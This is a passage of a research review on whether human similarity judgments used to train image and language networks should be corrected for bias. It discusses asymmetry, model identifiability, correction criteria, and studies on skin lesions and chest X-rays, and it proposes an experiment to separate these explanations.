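Asymmetry in similarity judgments may be smaller than its reputation suggests. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate pairs of animals and countries from 1 to 9, with half the students seeing each direction. When the students saw only animals and countries, the animal ratings averaged 4.88 in both directions, and the country ratings averaged 5.48 and 5.39. Five of the pairs came from Tversky's study, and these showed no asymmetry either. A second experiment also found none in the similarity ratings. An asymmetry appeared only when the same people rated both directions, and Aguilar and Medin conclude that it occurs under "quite circumscribed conditions". If they are right, a network aligned to symmetric similarity ratings would miss little of how people judge similarity.

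But where people do give asymmetric answers, there is a respectable argument that they reflect something useful. *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (Poth, 2022) examines a 2001 proposal by Tenenbaum and Griffiths that connects similarity to how likely one thing is to have a property, given that another thing has it. In a simplified version, every feature counts equally, and the probability is the share of the first item's features that the second also has. With the numbers above, a property of North Korea extends to China with probability 5/8 (about 0.63), and a property of China extends to North Korea with probability 5/13 (about 0.38). A careful reasoner should give different answers in the two directions, because China has more features that North Korea lacks than the reverse, so averaging the answers to about 0.5 discards a real difference.

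There are two problems with using the Bayesian account to defend the judgments. Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, points out that Tenenbaum and Griffiths weight the distinctive features the opposite way from Tversky. In their formula, the similarity of North Korea to China depends on generalizing from China to North Korea, which makes it lower than the similarity of China to North Korea, while people usually rate it higher. One could reverse the direction of generalization to match, but then the formula would be chosen to fit the data and the theory would not have predicted them. Poth objects that the Bayesian account unifies patterns of generalization and should complement similarity-based explanations, not replace them. On that view, generalization can be rationally asymmetric even if similarity ratings are asymmetric for some other reason.

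So removing the asymmetry might discard information, and the evidence doesn't show how much. Even a real bias can be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent that is near a hole and can choose between two rewards. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic agent risks going for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one it prefers. In the same way, researchers who know that prominence causes an asymmetry could use its size to estimate how much people know about each country, but not if they symmetrize the answers first.

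Researchers can also keep the asymmetry. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) proposes a measure that compares what remains of documents after accounting for another document, called the conditioning document. Swapping the reference and conditioning documents changes what remains, and therefore the score. The measure needs no adjustable weights like Tversky's $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle it

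A researcher might try to avoid the philosophical question by fitting several candidate structures to the human answers and keeping the one that predicts them best. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how reliable this is when the true structure is known.

One study fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human answers from THINGS, using the same kind of penalty as in the global transform. It then adjusted the randomness of each network's predictions until the simulated answers were as variable as people's. Each network in turn generated artificial answers to replace the human ones. The researchers refitted all 20 networks to those answers, starting from their original representations, and checked whether the network that had generated the answers predicted new ones best.

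The true source ranked first less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Picking at random would be right 5% of the time, so the answers do carry information, but more than a fifth of the conclusions would still be wrong with more data than almost any study collects. Adding ten more networks lowered the success rate with 4.2 million triplets to about 70%.

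The errors were systematic. One CLIP network was often identified as the source when another network had generated the answers. Networks whose arrangement of images changed most during fitting were among the hardest to identify, which makes sense because a flexible transformation can make different starting arrangements look alike. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Stricter fitting made the true source easier to identify but made the networks worse at predicting human answers.

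Researchers face a harder problem in practice. Avitan and Golan point out that with real data the true source, the human representation, isn't among the candidates. Their simulated judges also had no bias beyond what the fitted networks had absorbed from THINGS, and nobody had to decide whether any answer was a mistake. If the best-fitting network often has the wrong structure even under these conditions, a better fit is poor evidence that one set of corrected judgments is closer to what people really find similar. Confusing two networks that predict equally well may not matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions.

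### Three ways to draw the line

Researchers can't tell error from legitimate judgment using the answers alone, so they need another criterion. The proposals in earlier sections each rely on one of the following.

| Criterion | An answer is an error if | Main assumption | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside outcomes | It conflicts with a result obtained without the judgments | The result is what similarity should predict in this use | Whoever chooses the outcome |
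| Later endorsement | The judge withdraws it after learning more | Reflection leads to a stable answer | The judge, and whoever presents the facts |
| Task performance | A network does better when trained without it | The test resembles the eventual use | Whoever chooses the test |

Outcomes measured independently of the judges are the firmest basis for identifying errors. Biopsies would show that both answers about shade are wrong, even if every judge defended them. Researchers must still choose which outcome to use, because a clinic could reasonably care about which lesions need treatment instead of which have the same diagnosis. The comparison between North Korea and China has no obvious equivalent of a biopsy. If the purpose were to predict facts about one country from facts about the other, however, researchers could count how often predictions in each direction succeed, and they might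 find that the asymmetry is correct.

Endorsement suits cases where the aim is to capture people's own sense of similarity. Researchers could show a participant her ratings of the two countries in both directions and ask whether she stands by them. In Aguilar and Medin's last experiment, people who rated both directions did give different ratings, which suggests that the asymmetry is not just a difference between groups. But endorsement can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox by Slovic and Tversky, in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. They also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. A researcher who uses endorsement to remove the effects of question order may therefore reintroduce them.

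Performance is the most practical criterion because it doesn't require knowing the truth or interviewing people again. Researchers train one network on each version of the target and keep whichever performs better. The result depends heavily on the test. Classifying photographs with a symmetric distance measure would never reveal a loss from removing asymmetry from the judgments, but a system that has to predict an unfamiliar item's properties from a familiar one's might perform worse.

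The criteria can also conflict. A dermatologist may group a melanoma with a harmless lesion because both patients need the same follow-up appointment, and stand by that choice after seeing the biopsies. A rule based on diagnoses would change her answer, while a rule based on what she endorses would keep it. The choice between the rules depends on whether the network is meant to identify diseases or plan appointments.

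## Whether a corrected target keeps the gain in generalization

A network's purpose determines which answers count as errors and where the labels for a new task come from. Muttenthaler and colleagues obtained their gains from raw judgments, on tasks whose labels were mostly everyday names for things. A target corrected towards biopsy results may help more when the labels come from biopsies than when they come from ordinary people.

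### Adding the label-giver to the channel

In the channel argument, a learner whose similarity structure disagrees with the teacher's on a share $\varepsilon$ of triplets needs at least $1/(1-H(\varepsilon))$ answers to receive one useful bit. That minimum is 1.0 when they never disagree, about 1.9 at 10% disagreement and 3.6 at 20%. Sucholutsky and Griffiths assume that people design the tasks or can solve them easily. For problems such as protein folding, where human representations may not help, they recommend aligning a network with the laws that govern the system.

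Skin lesions fall in between, because people can see and compare them but a laboratory determines the right answer. The analysis then involves a target, a learner and a label-giver. Researchers fit the learner to the target before it sees any labels for the new task. If the learner reproduces the target exactly, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triplets on which the target and the label-giver disagree. This extension and the arithmetic below are illustrations based on Sucholutsky and Griffiths' formula and do not come from their paper.

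Suppose a correction repairs a share $q$ of the triplets on which the raw target disagrees with the label-giver, and spoils a share $r$ of those on which they agree. The new disagreement is

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon(1-q) + (1-\varepsilon)r.$$

If raw judgments disagree with biopsies on 20% of triplets, and a correction repairs half of those and spoils 5% of the others, then $\varepsilon' = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14$, and the number of answers needed per useful bit falls from 3.6 to 2.4. The correction stops helping when $\varepsilon q = (1-\varepsilon)r$, which happens here at $r = 0.125$. Agreements outnumber disagreements four to one, so spoiling one agreement in eight cancels out repairing half the errors. More accurate raw judgments leave less room for mistakes in the correction. If they disagreed with biopsies on only 5% of triplets, a correction that repaired half of those would do net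 harm if it spoiled more than about 2.6% of the agreements.

The same correction looks different if the people who gave the raw judgments also supply the labels, for example because the network sorts a photo library for them. It changes 14% of their answers (half of 20%, plus 5% of 80%). These are the minimum numbers of answers per useful bit:

| Label-giver | Raw target | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|
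| Biopsy | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| The people who gave the raw judgments | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The two figures for the corrected target are equal only because the correction repairs exactly half of the errors.

A real network also misses some of its target. If it misses a share $\delta$ at random, its total disagreement with the label-giver, $\varepsilon_{\text{total}}$, satisfies

$$1 - 2\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = (1-2\varepsilon)(1-2\delta).$$

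If the network misses 10% of the answers in either target, the cost with biopsy labels is 5.8 for the raw target and 3.9 for the corrected one. But a corrected target may depend on features the network doesn't encode, which would make it harder to fit. If the network missed 17% of the corrected answers and 10% of the raw ones, the advantage would disappear.

These figures assume that disagreements fall at random, but biases cluster on particular items. Suppose a fifth of the lesions are pale melanomas, and raw judgments misplace them on 80% of triplets and the other lesions on 5%. The average is still 20%. A classifier would learn the other lesions easily, but it would tend to put a new pale melanoma with the harmless lesions around it. A correction that halved the errors on every kind of lesion would leave pale melanomas at 40% disagreement, which takes about 34 times as many triplets as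 error-free judgments would. A correction that removed only the bias about shade might bring them down to 5%, like the rest, which takes about 1.4 times as many. The average disagreement is therefore a poor guide unless researchers also know which items it comes from.

### Melanoma images in 2018

In older work, Codella and colleagues came close to testing a corrected target against a raw one. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, first trained on photographs of faces because few networks trained on human skin existed. Their data were the 2,000 training images and 600 test images from a 2017 public competition on melanoma detection.

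To classify a lesion, their system finds the $k$ training images nearest to it and uses the fraction diagnosed as melanoma as the lesion's score. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen lesion of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

They trained the representation on triplets of two similar images, $a$ and $b$, and a dissimilar one, $c$. The loss is

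$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 + D(a,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(D(a,c) + D(b,c)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two representations. This works like the loss in the wound study, but with a margin of 1 and with the distances from $c$ to the two similar images averaged.

The versions differed in where the triplets came from. One network learned from disease labels alone, and another from disease labels together with a non-expert's visual groupings of 1,700 images. This non-expert did not know the diagnoses, so the 37 groups could mix melanomas with harmless lesions. For the remaining versions, a non-expert sorted lesions by appearance within each diagnosis, making 20 groups of melanomas, 12 of seborrheic keratoses (harmless waxy growths) and 15 of ordinary moles. The groupings within diagnoses count as corrected judgments in a simple sense, because they never put a melanoma with a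 mole.

Codella and colleagues then applied what they call hierarchical triplet logic. Each triplet contains two similar images, which share a diagnosis and a visual group, and one dissimilar image with a different diagnosis. Images that share a diagnosis but not a group, called cousins, are never used as the dissimilar image. For example, training pulls two dark melanomas together and pushes a dark mole away from them, but it never pushes a pale melanoma away. A non-hierarchical version used the same groups but allowed cousins as dissimilar images, so it could also push the pale melanoma away.

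The table gives AUC for different numbers of neighbours and how many of the ten nearest images, on average, matched the non-expert's view of similarity.

| Training target | AUC, 3 neighbours | AUC, 10 neighbours | AUC, 40 neighbours | Matches among 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels alone | 0.734 | 0.757 | 0.776 | 2.63 |
| Disease labels and groups made without the diagnosis | 0.704 | 0.754 | 0.760 | 3.15 |
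| Groups made within the diagnosis, cousins pushed apart | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.776 | 3.79 |
| Groups made within the diagnosis, cousins left alone | 0.729 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 3.66 |

The network trained with the hierarchical rule diagnosed better than the one trained on disease labels alone and matched lay similarity much better. Its diagnostic advantage held at 5, 10, 20 and 40 neighbours, but at three neighbours the network trained on disease labels alone did slightly better. Training on groups made without the diagnosis improved the match to lay similarity but lowered AUC at every number of neighbours, though by only 0.003 at ten.

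Grouping images within a diagnosis did not help by itself. When training pushed apart images with the same diagnosis but from different groups, such as two differently coloured melanomas, the network never beat the one trained on disease labels. Generalization improved only when training left the distance between such images alone, so how researchers turn corrected judgments into training triplets may matter as much as the correction.

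The comparison has several weaknesses. The network trained on groups made without the diagnosis learned from 1,700 images from a wider archive, while the hierarchical network learned from 1,000 of the competition's images and started from the network already trained on disease labels. A difference between them could come from the images or the starting point. The researchers also measured lay similarity using the groups made within diagnoses, which favours networks trained on those groups. Each grouping came from a single annotator, so that person's habits could have shaped the target.

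The paper gives no error bars. If a fifth of the 600 test images were melanomas, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.027. Every network was tested on the same images, so part of that error cancels in a comparison, but a difference of 0.017 could still easily be due to chance. All the networks also scored far below the best competition entry, which reached 0.874.

Codella and colleagues do offer a plausible reason for a real gain. They measured how well the image regions that contributed most to each comparison overlapped with outlines of the lesions. The score was 0.176 for the network trained on disease labels and 0.208 for the hierarchical one. Both scores are low, but the network trained on disease labels seemed to use more of the skin around the lesion, which may be irrelevant. People who group lesions by appearance usually look at the lesion itself, even if they have no training.

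### Removing answers that contradict the label

*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares raw and corrected answers more directly. Its networks help a person classify an image by showing the most similar labelled example from each class, and the person decides which example the image resembles more. The researchers trained each network on class labels and triplets together, using either raw triplets or a filtered set. The filter removed every answer in which the judge had put an image closer to a candidate from another class than to one from its own.

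They began with images of fictional insects and a simulated judge. Head size and body size determined the class, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. The researchers varied the weight the judge gave each feature to control how well its sense of similarity fitted the classes. They measured this fit by how often the judge's nearest neighbour for an image had the right class. The other columns show how often the judge chose the right class using each network's examples.

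| Fit between judge and classes | Labels alone | Labels and raw triplets | Labels and filtered triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3% | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 90.1% |
| 83% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Raw triplets made the examples less useful than they were with labels alone, except when the judge's similarity judgments matched the classes perfectly. Filtering helped most when the judge was worst and made no difference when there was nothing to remove, roughly as the three-party argument predicts, although here $r$ is zero because the filter never spoils a correct answer. With the two poorest judges, the filtered triplets gave no measurable gain over labels alone.

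To check whether filtering by class simply adds label information in another form, Liu and colleagues trained one network on triplets made from the labels without a judge, and another on triplets whose two candidates belonged to the same class and so carried no label information. With the judge at 92%, the examples from the first network led to the right class 72.3% of the time, well below the result with labels alone. The second reached 96.0%, slightly above the filtered triplets. The useful human information was therefore about similarity within classes. Codella and colleagues' hierarchical rule also uses human judgments for similarity within classes, while the diagnosis determines which classes lie apart.

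The researchers then collected real triplets from online workers, 4,000 on butterflies and moths and 2,000 on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Filtering removed 15.75% of the first set and 20.69% of the second. An answer can contradict the label only if exactly one candidate shares the reference image's class. With two equally common classes, this is true of about half of random triplets, so the workers contradicted the label in roughly 31% of the butterfly triplets where this was possible and 41% of the X-ray triplets. By the channel formula, each useful bit would take about 10 raw answers for the insects and more than 40 for the X-rays.

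However, classification accuracy hardly changed. On butterflies and moths, it was 97.5% with labels alone and with filtered triplets, and either 97.5% or 100% with raw triplets, depending on the size of the representation. That difference is one image in a test set of 40. On X-rays, every version scored between 95.4% and 97.3%, and labels alone did best. The networks had plenty of labels and were already near the maximum accuracy, so we can infer little from these results about learning from a few examples, where the earlier gains from human judgments appeared.

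Filtering reduced the match to lay similarity. On butterflies and moths, agreement with held-out triplets fell from 76.2% to 70.7% in the smaller representation. On X-rays, it fell from 60.2% to 56.1% in the larger one, which is lower than the 58.8% for the network trained only on labels.

Laypeople who saw examples from a network trained on labels and human triplets sorted butterflies from moths correctly 95.3% of the time, against 60.5% with examples from the label-only network and 77.5% with examples chosen at random from each class. On X-rays the figures were 79.1%, 63.8% and 65.9%. This is good evidence that human similarity judgments help when a layperson makes the final decision. It doesn't show how much the correction contributed, because for the butterflies the network trained on human judgments used filtered triplets, and no group saw examples from a network trained on raw ones.

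### Raw ratings, expert judgments and labels

Uncorrected lay answers can still improve diagnosis when researchers use them alongside the true labels. In *Multi-task Ensembles with Crowdsourced Features Improve Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Raumanns, Contar and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict both the diagnosis and crowd ratings of a lesion's asymmetry, border or colour. Adding one kind of rating had little effect, but combining several such networks raised the AUC from 0.794 to between 0.808 and 0.811. Averaging several networks often improves performance regardless of what they have learned, so the ratings may account for only part of the gain.

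Using a larger dataset of the same kind, Raumanns and Schouten (2021) found in *ENHANCE (ENriching Health data by ANnotations of Crowd and Experts)* that non-expert ratings correlated weakly with diagnosis and that different sources of ratings agreed poorly. Adding the ratings as extra training labels still improved diagnostic performance. The ratings describe single lesions rather than similarities between lesions, so they are only loosely comparable to triplets. Even so, the result weakens the idea that a high $\varepsilon$ makes lay judgments useless. A network trained on both ratings and diagnoses can learn whatever useful information the ratings contain and rely on the diagnoses for the rest.

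Training on labels does not necessarily make a model's similarities match an expert's judgments either. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), two radiologists judged which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. When compared with 300 answers from one of them, 18 public medical models agreed 42.7% to 51.3% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Seven models trained on the findings in the X-rays scored between 44.2% and 52.2%. Even when only one of the two X-rays shared a finding with the third, no model was clearly above chance. A radiologist's sense of clinical similarity evidently depends on much that a list of findings leaves out.

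The two radiologists agreed with each other on 73 of 100 triplets. If one supplied the target and the other the labels, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.27 and the cost about 6.3, higher than the 3.6 for a raw lay target that disagrees with biopsies on a fifth of triplets. With only 100 triplets, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie between 64% and 81%, which puts the cost between 3.3 and 17. Part of the disagreement is probably noise that a panel would average out, but an expert target may still have a high cost, even for tasks that experts label.

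Correcting a text network can improve its agreement with one standard while reducing it with another. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) describes a network further trained to place radiology reports near each other when their clinical attributes match. After this training, its similarity scores agreed better with counts of clinically significant errors in reports, with the rank correlation rising from 0.207 to 0.336 (1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones). Agreement with people's similarity ratings fell from 0.428 to 0.246 for sentences and from 0.575 to 0.494 for paragraphs. The original network would therefore be better for finding reports that read alike. The adapted one would be better for checking clinical errors, though a specialised scoring method did better than either at that task, at 0.445.

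### What correction costs for use with ordinary people

Some networks have to predict what ordinary people will think or do. A shop might use one to predict which products its customers will see as alternatives, and a researcher might use one in place of human participants. These networks should reproduce people's mistakes, but correcting the target removes them.

This loss can be large in language models. Developers start with a base model that predicts text, then post-train it largely on human preferences. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 real decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. For each decision, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option, without having it write anything, and measured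 how well these probabilities correlated with people's choices. The base model predicted the choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

Prompt format doesn't explain the result, because base models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost, whether both versions received identical plain text or both received the chat format that only the post-trained versions had learned.

The result reversed in simpler settings, where the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs for single-round games and 62 of 90 for choices between two lotteries. Even in the bargaining games, post-trained models predicted the first round better and lost their advantage from the second round on, when people could reward or punish their opponent's earlier behaviour. In the single-round games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium that game theory recommends, so leaning towards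 the recommended choice hurts a model's predictions less. Post-trained models followed that equilibrium more closely than base models did (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28).

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model from what people do towards what people endorse. They note that a general loss of ability would have made post-trained models worse everywhere. Most participants did not know they were playing against language models, and all the models compared had publicly released weights. Similarity judgments are also quite different from moves in a negotiation. Still, the analogy suggests that a corrected target would predict people well on the triplets the correction leaves alone and badly on those it changes. If the raw answers on the changed triplets were mostly consistent, as shared biases are, the loss of accuracy there could be severe.

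A correction that moved whole categories might also make a network's behaviour harder for its users to understand, even while its accuracy rose. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that their interpretability to people correlated strongly with how well they agreed with coarse human similarity judgments, but not significantly with their accuracy in classifying or outlining objects, though six models are very few for a correlation.

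In some uses, the goal is to recover a person's own perception. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) concerns systems that use brain recordings to identify what a person is looking at. If that person's brain treats a whale as a kind of fish, a network that correctly places whales near cows could make the recording harder to interpret.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

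To find out whether a corrected target keeps the gain in generalization, researchers need to vary the target and who provides the labels separately, while holding the network, the images and the number of judgments fixed. Codella and colleagues changed the images along with the target, and Liu and colleagues tested real networks that already had nearly all the labels they needed.

A suitable collection would be 4,000 photographs of biopsied skin lesions, half for fitting and half for testing, with no patient in both halves. The split matters because researchers would use biopsy results to correct the human judgments, so a network fitted to corrected judgments of the test images could have learned their diagnoses. Biopsied lesions are more suspicious than average, so the results would apply mainly to hard cases.

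Starting from one pre-trained network, the researchers would fit separate copies to different answers to the same 10,000 triplets:

| Target | Source of the answers | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Laypeople's answers as given | Repeats the earlier successes with human judgments |
| Corrected | The same answers, reversed where a biopsy contradicts them | Tests the correction |
| Expert | Dermatologists | Tests trained judgment |
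| Randomly altered | Raw answers, with as many random reversals as the correction made | Shows whether the choice of reversals matters |
| Labels only | Biopsy results, with a random choice where they don't settle a triplet | Shows whether human similarity adds anything |

An unfitted copy would be the baseline. The dermatologists' part is demanding but feasible. Kabus and colleagues had 513 triplets from one specialist. Collecting 10,000 would take ten specialists answering 1,000 each, and at ten seconds per triplet, each would spend a little under three hours.

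The same number of answers from laypeople and dermatologists may carry different amounts of information if one group is more consistent, so each person should answer some triplets twice and some that others in their group also answer. The noise ceiling can also be low, as in Avitan and Golan's tests, where it was 67.8% for THINGS. The researchers should therefore compare the copies on later tasks and treat agreement with held-out triplets as a check that the fitting worked.

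Researchers should fit each target twice, once with a linear transform, as in gLocal, and once by retraining the whole network, as in AligNet, because the dermatologists may use features that a linear transform can't produce.

Every copy would then learn three classification tasks on the same test photographs, from one, five or ten labelled examples per class. In the first task, the labels would be groups made by new laypeople. In the second, they would be dermatologists' judgments of whether each lesion needed treatment, monitoring or neither. In the third, they would be biopsy diagnoses. A few tasks with everyday objects would test whether correcting the lesion judgments had damaged the broad structure that produced most of the earlier gains.

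If the three-party argument is right, the raw target should do best on the laypeople's groups and the corrected or expert target on the biopsies. The expert target would probably also do best on treatment decisions, but the two radiologists' disagreement makes that less certain. If the corrected target also did best on the laypeople's groups, the correction probably removed noise as well as bias. If the raw target did best even on the biopsies, the correction destroyed something useful in people's similarity structure, and the case for corrected targets would be weak even in medicine. And if the randomly altered copy did as well as the corrected target, any gain over the raw target would not come from fixing the errors that the biopsies identified.

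The test set has to be large because the likely differences are small. gLocal improved CLIP's five-example accuracy by one or two percentage points. If exactly one of two copies classifies an image correctly on 15% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.6 points with 600 test images and 0.9 with 2,000. A two-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance with 600 images and just detectable with 2,000. Repeating each test with many different draws of the labelled examples would also reduce the variation that comes from the choice of examples.

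The researchers should also report accuracy separately for each kind of lesion, with pale melanomas as their own category, because overall accuracy could rise by two points even if the model missed more of those melanomas.
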